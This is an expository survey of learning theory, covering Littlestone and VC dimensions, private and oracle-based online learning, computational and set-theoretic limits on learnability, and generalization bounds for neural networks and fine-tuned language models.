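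Privacy also increases the number of mistakes in online learning, because the learner publishes a new hypothesis in every round. *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes* (Amartya Sanyal, October 2026) extends the lower bound for three point functions to every class of finite Littlestone dimension d ≥ 2. The expected number of mistakes must grow at least as (d/λ)(log T)^(2/3), provided τ is small enough. The best general upper bound, due to Lyu, is about d^9.5 log T for fixed privacy parameters. Sanyal also proves a mistake bound that does not grow with T for learners that release only their prediction for the current instance. Publishing a hypothesis reveals the learner's answer on every instance in every round, even when that round's example is uninformative.

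### The same boundary in mathematical logic

Model theory, a branch of logic, studies mathematical structures through the formulas that hold in them. A formula with two variables defines a hypothesis class. For example, "x ≥ y" over the real numbers gives the thresholds, with y as the cut point, and "x = y" gives the point functions. Logicians call a formula *NIP* ("not the independence property") if it cannot pick out every subset of arbitrarily large finite sets. Michael Laskowski pointed out in 1992 that a formula is NIP exactly when the class it defines has finite VC dimension.

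The corresponding connection to logic for the Littlestone dimension went unnoticed for much longer. Chase and Freitag (2018), in *Model Theory and Machine Learning*, observed that the Littlestone dimension equals the 2-rank, which Shelah had introduced in logic. The 2-rank is finite exactly when the formula is *stable*. For example, "x = y" is stable, while "x ≥ y" is NIP but not stable.

The link has been useful in both directions. Shelah's theorem on thresholds is central to the privacy proof above, and Moran and Yan also drew on model theory for their bound. Logicians had spent decades proving that particular structures are stable, and each proof supplies learnable classes. Chase and Freitag mention that learning theorists had lacked interesting infinite classes of finite Littlestone dimension. Bun and colleagues note that any class defined by polynomial equations of bounded degree has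 finite Littlestone dimension. For straight lines in space, for example, the learner can predict 0 until two points turn out to have label 1, and those two points determine the line. Classes defined by inequalities can have infinite Littlestone dimension, as half-planes do.

Logic and privacy lead to the same boundary, which suggests that the boundary is more than an accident of how Littlestone set up his game. But this is not evidence that the classes people want to learn have finite Littlestone dimension. Thresholds and half-planes, which are among the most ordinary classes, have infinite Littlestone dimension.

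### What the theorems justify

Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni argued in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007) that we should treat Hume's question about induction as a question about which methods are reliable. On this view, the VC theorem is a substantial answer, since it identifies the classes of rules for which picking the one with the fewest errors on the data is reliable.

David Corfield, Bernhard Schölkopf and Vapnik compared the theory with Karl Popper's idea that a scientific theory should be easy to refute. Popper measured this by the largest number d such that no d observations can contradict the theory. The VC dimension requires only that some set of d instances exists whose labels can never contradict it. For half-planes, Popper's number is 2 and the VC dimension is 3, because three points can contradict the class only if they lie on one line. The difference can be much larger. The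 sine class with infinite VC dimension always gives label 0 to the instance 0, so a single observation of label 1 there would refute the class, and Popper's number is 0. A guarantee that covers every distribution must use the VC dimension, because the data may all come from a shattered set.

A common objection is that the theorem justifies the method but not the choice of class. For example, if papayas are tasty only in the middle of the softness range, even the best threshold is a poor rule. Sterkenburg accepts this objection in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023). As in his earlier work with Grünwald, he justifies ERM only relative to the class it is given, even if that class is simple. He still defends simplicity as a means to an end. A smaller class gives a better guarantee, so we have reason to prefer it as long as we also have reason to think it contains a good rule.

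The objection is correct, but with a finite VC dimension the data can at least show that the class was a bad choice. Suppose the best threshold mislabels 25 per cent of a sample of 51,000 papayas. Uniform convergence then lets the learner conclude, with high confidence, that every threshold has a true error of at least about 20 per cent, and that it needs another class. A learner using the class of all labellings can never discover this from the sample, because some labelling always fits it perfectly. An online learner can also detect a bad class, because if the Standard Optimal Algorithm makes more than d mistakes, no hypothesis in the class fits all the labels.

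This check reveals a poor class but does not identify which class to try next. It also assumes that future papayas come from the same distribution as past ones, which is a large part of what Hume wanted justified. The online game drops that assumption, but a mistake bound then requires some rule in the class to fit all labels, past and future.

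## Whether a learnable class can be learned with limited computation

Neither the VC theorem nor Littlestone's limits how long the learner may compute, so a class can count as learnable even though no computer could learn it in practice. For example, a cipher with 128-bit keys defines a class in which each instance is a message and its label is the first bit of the encrypted message. Each key gives one hypothesis, so the class has 2^128 hypotheses and both dimensions are at most 128. If the labels come from one of the keys, 1,835 independent examples are enough for ERM to reach an error of at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. In the online game, halving makes at most 128 mistakes. But ERM has to find a key that fits the examples, and halving has to count the votes of all the keys that fit the labels so far. If the cipher is secure, no feasible program predicts the labels noticeably better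 than a coin flip. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Valiant proved that small logical formulas are also hard to learn in this sense if problems such as factoring large numbers are hard.

### Computing the dimensions

The Standard Optimal Algorithm has a difficulty of its own, because every prediction requires calculating the Littlestone dimensions of two groups of surviving hypotheses.

Suppose a finite class is given as a table with a row for each hypothesis and a column for each instance. Both dimensions are at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rows, so a program can find the VC dimension by checking every set of instances up to that size. This takes about N^(log N) steps for a table of size N, and a search through mistake trees finds the Littlestone dimension in similar time. With a million hypotheses and a million instances, there are about 8 × 10^96 sets of 19 instances to check.

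Predicting optimally is about as hard as computing the Littlestone dimension. Moti Frances and Ami Litman showed in 1998 how to compute the dimension quickly using any optimal learner as a subroutine. But a learner that makes a few extra mistakes may be very fast, and some of these learners, such as Winnow, never compute a dimension.

In 2017 Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein proved that, if the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) holds, no algorithm for computing either dimension is much faster than the exhaustive search, even if it only has to come within a certain constant factor of the right answer. ETH is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. ETH states that, for some constant c above zero, every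 algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

Manurangsi and Rubinstein convert a 3-SAT formula into a table whose size N is about 2^√n. Log N is then about √n, so N^(log N) is about 2^n. An algorithm that found the dimension in far fewer than N^(log N) steps would solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows.

### What remains now that the hypothesis is false

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that ETH is false. The next day, Anthropic published an independent refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of this refutation on 16 October without human input. The blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))), times a polynomial. As n grows, this exponent falls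 below every fixed fraction of n. A month later, Cook reported a simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, sets out several versions of ETH. The original can fail even if each constant c requires a different algorithm, while the *uniform* version fails only if a single algorithm works for every c. The new algorithms refute both, along with a third version, which fails only if the rate of improvement is also computable. They also refute the version for randomised algorithms that Manurangsi and Rubinstein had assumed, because a deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomised one.

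A weaker assumption, the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, has not been refuted. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed it in 1990, and one form states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. It allows an exponent of n/log n but not n^0.99, and the new algorithms' exponent exceeds n^0.99 for large n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for restating lower bounds under this assumption. If a conversion turns formulas of size s into problems with a parameter k of about √s, the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out running times of 2^(k^(2−ε)).

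In Manurangsi and Rubinstein's conversion, log N is such a parameter, so the rule excludes any algorithm that computes either dimension in N^((log N)^(1−ε)) steps. Their theorem already included a loss of this size in the exponent, so it appears to hold almost unchanged when the randomised Satisfiability Hypothesis replaces ETH.

Some of the other evidence does not depend on ETH. Molter starts from the assumption that no algorithm can find k mutually connected nodes in a network of n nodes in F(k) × n^c steps, where F is any computable function and c does not depend on k. In 1993 Rodney Downey, Patricia Evans and Michael Fellows showed that, under this assumption, any algorithm that decides whether the VC dimension is at least d needs a number of steps in which the exponent of N grows with d.

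For an agent running on a real computer, the refutation makes no practical difference. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. A real agent is also rarely given its hypothesis class as a table. Marcus Schaefer proved around 2000 that computing the Littlestone dimension is PSPACE-complete when a short circuit describes the class, which makes it about as hard as playing a generalised board game perfectly.

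### Learning with a subroutine that fits data

Since computing the dimensions is infeasible, theorists have asked what a learner can do with ERM alone. An *ERM oracle* is a subroutine that carries out ERM over H on any labelled examples the learner submits. The learner may call it as often as it likes but has no other access to H. Wu (2026) points out in *The Complexity of Oracle-Efficient Realizable Transductive Learning* that gradient-based training often approximates such an oracle for models with adjustable parameters. An agent that can retrain a model but cannot examine all the models it might have trained has roughly this kind of access to H.

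With independent examples, a learner needs only the oracle. Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren proved in 2016 that the oracle helps much less in the online game. With N hypotheses and an oracle that answers in one step, a learner needs on the order of √N steps in total before its regret per round becomes small, while Hedge, which updates every weight, needs about N. For a class of 2^40 hypotheses, the oracle reduces the work from about a trillion steps to about a million. With independent examples, the number of steps is proportional to log₂N, which is 40 for this class.

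This lower bound depends on the number of hypotheses, so it doesn't settle what happens in an infinite class of small Littlestone dimension. A learner that always follows the oracle's latest answer can make many mistakes, as ERM did when it made 999 on the 1,000 point functions. Taking a majority vote among three answers limits the learner to three mistakes, however many point functions there are. The learner follows the oracle's first rule until it errs, then the second until that errs, and then asks for a third and predicts with the majority of the three. No two of the rules give label 1 to the same instance, so the majority prediction is always 0. The next mistake therefore reveals the instance whose label is 1, and the oracle must then return the correct rule.

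Angelos Assos and co-authors showed in 2023 that an ERM oracle is enough to learn every class of finite Littlestone dimension d, with a mistake bound of C^d for an unspecified constant C. A year later, Alexander Kozachinskiy and Tomasz Steifer simplified the proof and obtained a bound of order 256^d. Their oracle only has to find a hypothesis that fits examples the adversary has already shown. They also proved that no deterministic learner using that oracle can guarantee fewer than 3^d mistakes.

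The number of mistakes can still be exponential in d when the learner may ask the oracle about examples it has made up. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025) proved in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* that even a randomised learner with any finite number of such calls must make on the order of 2^d mistakes on some classes. The table shows these bounds for d = 10, leaving out unspecified constants.

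| Access to the class | Mistakes in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge and unlimited computation | 10 |
| ERM on any examples, randomised learner | at least about 1,000 (Attias and colleagues) |
| ERM on examples already shown, deterministic learner | at least about 59,000 (Kozachinskiy and Steifer) |
| The same, using the best known algorithm | at most about 10^24 (Kozachinskiy and Steifer) |

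Attias and colleagues show that, in the agnostic game, the regret must be at least of order √(T × 2^d) for some classes, whereas a learner with full knowledge achieves √(dT). For d = 10, the first quantity is about ten times the second.

All these lower bounds apply to the hardest classes and to learners that know nothing about H beyond the oracle's answers. An engineer who knows that the labels depend on a few words can use Winnow instead. The bounds still rule out a general-purpose method that turns any good fitting procedure into a good online learner.

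### Knowing the instances in advance

The learner can avoid the exponential computation in the *transductive* version of the game, where it sees all T instances before the game starts and only the labels are hidden. Attias and colleagues need only a weaker oracle, which reports whether some hypothesis fits a set of labelled examples but does not return one. The learner builds a list of all the labellings that H allows, one instance at a time, by asking whether each labelling so far can be extended with 0 and whether it can be extended with 1. The Sauer–Shelah lemma keeps the list short, so a class of VC dimension d requires on the order of T^(d+1) calls. For thresholds and 1,000 instances, that is about a million calls. Halving over the 1,001 labellings on the list then makes at most 9 mistakes.

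For papaya rectangles, with VC dimension 4, the same bound is about 10^15 calls. Wu's paper proves that no other method can match halving on every class with a number of calls polynomial in T, even if the oracle accepts arbitrary weights on the examples. With a million rounds and 2^1,000 hypotheses, halving makes at most 1,000 mistakes, while a learner restricted to polynomially many calls must make on the order of √(T log₂N), or about 32,000, on some class of this size. An older method reaches that rate with two calls per round.

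Wu proves the lower bound with a chain of problems in which the oracle reveals almost nothing about each problem until the learner knows the correct labels for the one before. The class contains many decoy hypotheses, and the useful hypotheses for the second problem all require the correct labels for the first. Without those labels, a decoy almost always fits the learner's queries better than a useful hypothesis. The mistakes on the separate problems add up, and their total grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. The decoys don't mislead Halving, because it counts every hypothesis instead of querying for the best one.

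Randomness can reduce the number of oracle calls. Suppose 1,000 papayas have an order of ripeness that the learner does not know, and those up to some cutoff have label 1. The learner picks an undecided papaya at random and asks the oracle for a rule that fits the known labels and gives this papaya label 1. If the oracle always returns the smallest set of 1s that fits, the set contains the chosen papaya and everything before it. The learner predicts 1 inside this set and 0 outside it, and its next mistake shows whether the cutoff comes before or after the chosen papaya. A random choice tends to split the undecided papayas fairly evenly, so the expected numbers of mistakes and calls both grow only with log T.

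Li (2026) proved in *An Exponential Deterministic—Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity* that a deterministic learner cannot do this. The adversary can foresee each choice and arrange the order so that each call settles the label of just one papaya. The learner's mistakes and calls then total at least 1,000. But the result depends on which of the fitting rules the oracle returns. If it returns the middle one, the oracle itself does the bisection, and a deterministic learner makes at most 10 calls and 10 mistakes. Two training procedures that fit the data equally well can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to an online learner.

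### Learners that have to be programs

For some classes of finite VC dimension, no program can compute the oracle's answers, however long it runs. In the fundamental theorem of PAC learning, a learner is any mathematical function from samples to hypotheses, whether or not a computer could evaluate it. In 2020 Sushant Agarwal and co-authors required both the learner and the hypotheses it returns to be computable, and showed that finite VC dimension then no longer guarantees that a class can be learned.

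One example uses the halting problem, which is that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For each program i, take two instances, a_i and b_i. The class contains a rule that gives label 1 to a_i alone and, if program i stops, another that gives label 1 to only a_i and b_i. This class has VC dimension 1. Now suppose that a_i and b_i are equally likely and always have label 1. The best error in the class is zero if program i stops and 1/2 otherwise. A successful learner that must return a rule from the class could therefore be used to decide whether program i stops, so it cannot be computable.

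A learner that may return rules outside the class has no trouble here, since it can give label 1 to both instances without checking program i. Agarwal and co-authors asked whether this freedom always helps, and in 2022 Tom Sterkenburg showed that it doesn't. Roughly, his construction reserves a block of instances for each possible learning program and sample size. By the no-free-lunch argument, the program fails on some labelling of its block, and the class contains a rule that uses this labelling on the block and gives label 0 elsewhere. The class has only one such rule per block, so its VC dimension is 1, yet every program fails on some block. In 2023 Valentino Delle Rose and co-authors found the condition that replaces finite VC dimension. For some number k, a program must be able to take any k instances and output a labelling that no hypothesis in H produces.

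These failures occur in the agnostic case, where possibly no hypothesis in H fits the sample. If a program can list the hypotheses in H and one of them is sure to fit, the learner can go through the list until it finds one that does. Without that guarantee, the learner cannot determine whether a better hypothesis comes later in the list.

The same search works as an oracle in the realizable online game. Niki Hasrati and Shai Ben-David showed in 2023 that some classes whose hypotheses a program can list have finite Littlestone dimension but no computable Standard Optimal Algorithm, and that the best mistake bound for computable learners can exceed the dimension. They left open whether every such class has a computable learner with some finite bound. Every such class does, because the search can answer all the queries made by the oracle algorithms of Assos and co-authors and of Kozachinskiy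 and Steifer. Requiring the learner to be computable can therefore add many mistakes in this game, but the number stays finite.

Every real agent is a program, so these restrictions apply to it. But the known counterexamples have the halting problem or a list of all programs built into them. A program can carry out ERM for rectangles, half-planes or networks with finite-precision weights, and an agent learning these classes is far more likely to run out of time than to meet an uncomputable problem.

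### A learning problem that set theory does not decide

Agarwal and co-authors were responding to a 2019 result by Shai Ben-David and co-authors, who described a learning problem for which the standard axioms of mathematics do not determine whether a learner exists. In this problem, an unknown distribution puts all its probability on finitely many points of [0,1]. The learner sees a sample and must, with probability at least 2/3, name a finite set of points that has probability at least 2/3 under the distribution.

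No numbered list contains all the points of [0,1]. If the points did come from a numbered list, the learner could return every point up to the highest-numbered one in its sample. That set would be finite and contain the whole sample, and the learner could reconstruct it from that one example. This is a form of sample compression, so the set would probably also cover most of the distribution.

The *continuum hypothesis* is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If it holds, the points of [0,1] have an ordering in which the points before any given one can form a numbered list. The learner can then keep two examples, the latest one in this ordering and whichever of the others has the highest number on that point's list. These two determine a finite set that contains the sample, so the problem is learnable. Kurt Gödel and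 Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory can neither refute nor prove the continuum hypothesis. In some versions of set theory where it fails, the set of real numbers is so large that no learner exists.

This kind of undecidability cannot affect the two conditions for labels 0 and 1. Whether H shatters some set of d instances depends only on how its hypotheses label finite sets. Ben-David and co-authors conclude that no dimension defined in terms of finite sets like this can determine learnability in every learning problem. Similar undecidability arises in some bandit problems, where an agent learns only from the actions it takes.

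The learner in this problem is a function on real numbers of unlimited precision. It uses an ordering that exists only as a consequence of the axioms, and a program cannot follow that ordering. The difficulty disappears on a computer, because there are only finitely many 64-bit numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner can return all of them.

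## Classes of very large or infinite dimension that are learned anyway

Neural networks learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension would seem to require. A *neural network* computes its answer in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable *weights*, adds them up, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The arrangement of the units defines a hypothesis class, with one hypothesis for each setting of the weights. Training usually uses *stochastic gradient descent*, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the errors on a few examples at a time. The VC theorem could still explain why this works if training reached only a small, simple part of the class, but a 2016 experiment made that explanation very hard to maintain.

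### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories, such as birds, cats and trucks. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The networks still fitted almost every label, although the labels had no relation to the images, and training took at most a few times longer.

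| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, small version | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

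With random labels, test accuracy was about what guessing would give. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels.

These figures come from training without *regularisation*, measures that discourage complicated rules. Adding it raised the Inception network's test accuracy only to about 89 per cent, so regularisation helps but does not explain most of the network's success.

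### Why the VC bound fails here

The experiment gives a lower bound on the VC dimension of the Inception network. Merging the ten categories into two groups of five turns each random label into a fair coin flip. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the chance that a class of dimension d can fit a random labelling of m images is at most the chance of getting d or fewer heads in m fair coin flips. For m = 50,000 and d = 24,500, this is less than one in 200,000. Since the network did fit the labels, its dimension is almost certainly above 24,500.

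The VC dimension of a neural network may be far higher than its number of weights. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed that networks whose units apply piecewise linear functions, the most common kind, have dimension at most of order WL log W for W weights in L layers, and that some reach order WL log(W/L). Their construction stores the labels in the binary digits of the weights, much like the sine class with one parameter. The instances are pairs (i, j), and the label of a pair is the i-th digit of the j-th stored weight. The first layer selects the weight and the later layers extract its digits. With 1,649,402 weights and 53 layers, such a network can shatter 143 million instances, but it needs weights with 100 binary digits. With 32-bit weights there are at most 2^(32W) hypotheses,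 so the dimension is at most 53 million.

With 50,000 examples, even a dimension of 24,500 makes the uniform convergence bound *vacuous*, meaning that every possible outcome satisfies it. The bound allows a gap of about 3 between training error and true error, but neither error can exceed 1.

A guarantee that holds for every probability distribution must also hold for one that assigns labels at random. On that distribution the network has a training error of 0 and a true error of 90 per cent. Any guarantee that depends only on the network, the training method and the sample size must therefore allow a gap of 90 percentage points, even when the labels are correct, and a better proof cannot reduce that gap. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the same experiment to argue against the idea that gradient descent reaches only a simple part of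 the class. If gradient descent did, the training error on random labels would have been high.

None of this contradicts the VC theorem, which concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a learner may still do well on a particular distribution, such as photographs of birds and trucks. Because these networks have finite dimension, the theorem does guarantee learning, but only from a vastly larger sample.

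Noisy labels show a further limit of uniform convergence. Suppose the labels are so noisy that even the best possible rule has a true error of 10 per cent. If a network fits its training data perfectly, its true error exceeds its training error by at least 10 percentage points, however large the sample. Its true error may still be close to the best possible, a situation researchers call *benign interpolation*.

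In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and co-authors measured the test error of several methods as they enlarged the class. The error fell at first, then rose as the class became just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. With still larger classes it fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Alicia Curth and co-authors replied in 2023 that, for some of these methods, the second fall disappears if one measures the size of the class differently. They did not cover deep networks.

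### Bounds that look at the trained network

One response is to measure the sizes of the weights instead of counting them. For example, half-spaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1. But if all the instances lie within distance 1 of the origin, and the boundaries must pass through the origin and stay at least 0.1 away from every instance (a distance called the *margin*), the half-spaces can shatter at most 100 instances, however large n is. Similar bounds exist for networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that these bounds are still uniform convergence results over a class, now selected by the size of the weights, and that they are typically vacuous for networks that fit their data perfectly.

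Others suggest that gradient descent tends to find simple rules among those that fit. Zhang and colleagues show that, for linear models, it converges to a solution with small weights. But Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual rule to low true error the way the VC theorem does for classes. Whether a rule counts as simple also depends on the language it is described in. This tendency may well suit photographs, but then the explanation depends on an assumption about photographs.

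A more successful approach gives each hypothesis its own bound. Before seeing the data, assign every hypothesis h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. This assignment is called a *prior*. For a single hypothesis, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2ε²m). Choose ε separately for each h so that this chance equals δP(h). The chances then add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis satisfies:

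true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

A natural choice is P(h) = 2^(−C), where C is the number of bits needed to describe h in some fixed code. The penalty is then small if the description is short compared with the sample. *PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea to learners that return a probability distribution over hypotheses. (This compresses the trained network, not the sample.)

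For 50,000 examples, this penalty is below 1 only if the description takes fewer than about 144,000 bits, which is less than a tenth of a bit per weight for the Inception network. A useful guarantee therefore requires compressing the trained network heavily without losing much accuracy.

### The tightest bounds for language models

Language models are much larger, but they also train on far more data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives a generalization bound for models whose size and training text grow together in the proportion that makes the best use of computing power. The number of weights per token (word fragment) stays roughly constant. The bound also depends on how much the loss varies between tokens and how much performance the model loses when its weights are stored less precisely. Both decrease as models grow, so the bound improves.

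*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts about 10,000 active features inside a model instead of a billion weights. Its bound for Gemma-2B guarantees a loss of at most 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 for random guessing and 6.43 measured on the data. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. Both bounds are non-vacuous but far above the models' actual losses.

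Much tighter bounds are possible for *fine-tuning*, which adjusts a model that has already been trained. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, by rewarding it for answers that a program could check in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Only the description of the changes adds to the bound, because the original model is fixed in advance.

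They first trained a fairly large set of changes, the teacher. They then trained a much smaller set, the student, to imitate it, and rounded each of the student's numbers to one of five values. The student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy and was on average 14,796 times more compressible. The bound's complexity term depends only on the length of the final description, so the teacher could be any size.

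The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above that of the original model and only 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. The formula above shows why compression matters so much. With 456,285 mathematics questions, changes that take 6,000 bits to describe would lower the guarantee by about 7 points, and changes that take a million bits would lower it by 87.

This result explains the fine-tuning but not the original model's abilities, which are part of the prior. The theorem also requires a prior that does not depend on the sample, which is hard to verify if the questions were public before the original model was trained. Zhu and colleagues add that the guarantee holds only for questions from the same distribution, and that nobody has shown the method works for much larger models. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more general objection to compression bounds. The theorem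 holds for any prior, but the bound is tight only if rules that fit the data have short descriptions, which is again an assumption about the data.

### Mistake bounds that depend on the truth

Some classes of infinite dimension are also learnable if the bound can vary with the hypothesis. For example, consider the threshold class whose instances and cut points are the positive integers. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite because, for every k, the first 2^k cut points give dimension k. A learner can still have a finite mistake bound for each cut point, though no single bound covers them all.

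The learner gives each cut point t the weight 2^(−t), so the weights add up to 1. It then runs a weighted version of halving, predicting the label with the larger surviving weight. Each mistake removes at least half of the surviving weight, so at most 2^(−M) remains after M mistakes. The true cut point t always survives, so 2^(−t) ≤ 2^(−M), and the learner makes at most t mistakes.

Weights that shrink more slowly give a much better bound. The weights 1/(t(t+1)) also add up to 1, and they limit the learner to log₂(t(t+1)) mistakes. For a cut point of one million, that is at most 39 mistakes instead of a million.

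The method extends to any list of classes H₁, H₂, H₃, … in which H_i has finite Littlestone dimension d_i. The learner runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm for each class, gives the i-th algorithm the starting weight 2^(−i), and combines their predictions by weighted majority. If the truth is in H_i, the learner makes at most 2.41 × (d_i + i) mistakes. In 2024 Zhou Lu proved that a learner can guarantee finitely many mistakes for every truth in a class, with a bound that may depend on the truth, exactly when the class is the union of such a list.

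Thresholds on [0,1] fail this test. Any infinite set of cut points gives infinite Littlestone dimension, so each class in the list could contain only finitely many cut points, and a list of finite sets cannot cover every real number in the interval.

### Structural risk minimisation

A similar method for the batch protocol is Vapnik's *structural risk minimisation*. Suppose papayas are tasty in several separate ranges of softness, and nobody knows how many. The class of all unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension, but unions of at most k intervals have dimension 2k. We can divide the permitted failure probability δ among these classes, for example by giving the k-th class δ/(k(k+1)). Uniform convergence then holds for all the classes at once, with a larger tolerance for larger k. The learner chooses the rule with the smallest sum of training error and tolerance.

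With a million papayas and 95 per cent confidence, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound gives tolerances of 1.7 points for one interval, 2.7 for three and 12.8 for a hundred. Suppose the best rules of each kind have training errors of 20, 5 and 4 per cent. Adding the tolerances to these errors gives 21.7, 7.7 and 16.8 per cent, so the learner chooses three intervals. Using a hundred intervals instead would lower the training error by one point but raise the tolerance by 10.1. This theory does not explain networks that fit noisy data perfectly either, because they are not chosen by balancing training error against tolerance.

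In 1994 Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai studied learning in which the sample size may depend on the true hypothesis but not on the distribution of the instances. They showed that a class is learnable in this *non-uniform* sense exactly when it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension.

### The class of all programs

The class of all rules that a computer can evaluate is countable, because each rule has a program. It has infinite VC and Littlestone dimension, because a program can contain any finite table of labels. If we use a language in which no program is the beginning of another, and give each program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), the weights add up to at most 1. Weighted halving then makes at most ℓ mistakes when the shortest program for the true rule has ℓ bits.

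In the batch protocol, the learner can return the shortest program that fits the examples. If a 1,000-bit program computes the true function, 13,923 examples are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. Changing the programming language increases the program length ℓ by at most the length of a translator, but a long translator can make the bound useless for a small sample.

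No program can achieve the online guarantee for all computable rules. Suppose a program L predicted the labels of 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, and made only finitely many mistakes on every computable rule. We can run L to compute the rule that gives each number the opposite of L's prediction. This rule therefore belongs to the class, yet L gets every label wrong. Weighted halving avoids this contradiction only because it is not computable. It requires determining which programs always produce an answer, which no program can do.

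A time limit on the candidate programs makes the method computable, but the learner may still have to search through about 2^1,000 of them. The mistake bound also assumes that the list contains the true rule, so it gives no guarantee if the prior assigns that rule zero weight.

### Three learning rates

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, published in 2021, let the guarantee depend on the distribution as well. In practice, they argue, the source of the data stays the same while the learner collects more examples. The PAC guarantee instead allows a different worst-case distribution for each sample size. They therefore asked how fast the expected error falls with the number of examples, n, for each fixed distribution in the realizable case. For every class with at least three hypotheses, there are only three possible answers:

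| Best possible rate | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, like e^(−n) | No infinite mistake tree | Thresholds on the whole numbers |
| Linear, like 1/n | An infinite mistake tree, but no infinite VCL tree | Thresholds on the real numbers |
| Arbitrarily slow | An infinite VCL tree | All labellings of the whole numbers |

Thresholds on the whole numbers are a simple example of the exponential rate. Suppose the learner places its threshold at the smallest example with label 1. Let x be the smallest instance with label 1 that can occur, and let p be its probability. Once x has appeared in the sample, the learner makes no further errors. The chance that x has not appeared after n examples is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, that is about 1 in 23,000.

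The PAC rate for the same class is still only 1/n, because the worst-case distribution can change with n and have p = 1/n. The learner then fails to see x in its sample about 37 per cent of the time, and its error is 1/n when that happens. But no single distribution has p = 1/n for every n.

The condition for the exponential rate depends on the difference between an infinite tree and finite trees of unlimited depth. Thresholds on the whole numbers have mistake trees of every finite depth. But if the instance at the top of a tree is x and its label is 1, only x cut points remain, so that side can continue for at most log₂ x more levels. No single tree can therefore be infinite. On the real line, every interval between two instances contains infinitely many cut points, so repeated bisection produces an infinite tree.

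Bousquet and colleagues show that the same condition determines what is possible in the online game. If the class has no infinite mistake tree, some learner makes only finitely many mistakes on every sequence; otherwise, an adversary can force a mistake in every round. The adversary in this game only has to keep the labels consistent with some hypothesis at each finite stage, whereas Lu's theorem requires one hypothesis to fit the whole sequence. For example, thresholds with rational cut points can be listed, so weighted halving makes finitely many mistakes if the true cut point is rational. But an adversary that need not commit to a cut point can keep forcing mistakes by bisecting towards an irrational number.

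Bousquet and colleagues get an exponential rate from an online learner of this kind by running it separately on many batches of the data and taking a majority vote. If the batches are long enough, most of them produce a hypothesis with zero error. The chance that half of them fail then shrinks exponentially with the number of batches. The right batch length depends on the unknown distribution, so their learner estimates it by testing the hypotheses from one half of the data on the other half.

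The boundary between linear and arbitrarily slow rates depends on a tree that combines both dimensions. In a *VCL tree*, the top node holds one instance, each node on the next level holds two, and so on, with one branch for every possible labelling of a node's instances. Each path therefore passes through larger and larger shattered sets. Thresholds cannot shatter two points, so they have no infinite VCL tree.

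A class of infinite VC dimension can still have an exponential rate. Suppose papayas come in crates numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where crate k holds k papayas and only one crate contains any tasty ones. Any papayas in that crate may be tasty, so the class shatters every crate. A learner can predict 0 until it sees a tasty papaya, which shows which crate has the tasty ones. If it is crate k, only the k − 1 other papayas in it remain uncertain, so the learner makes at most k mistakes in total.

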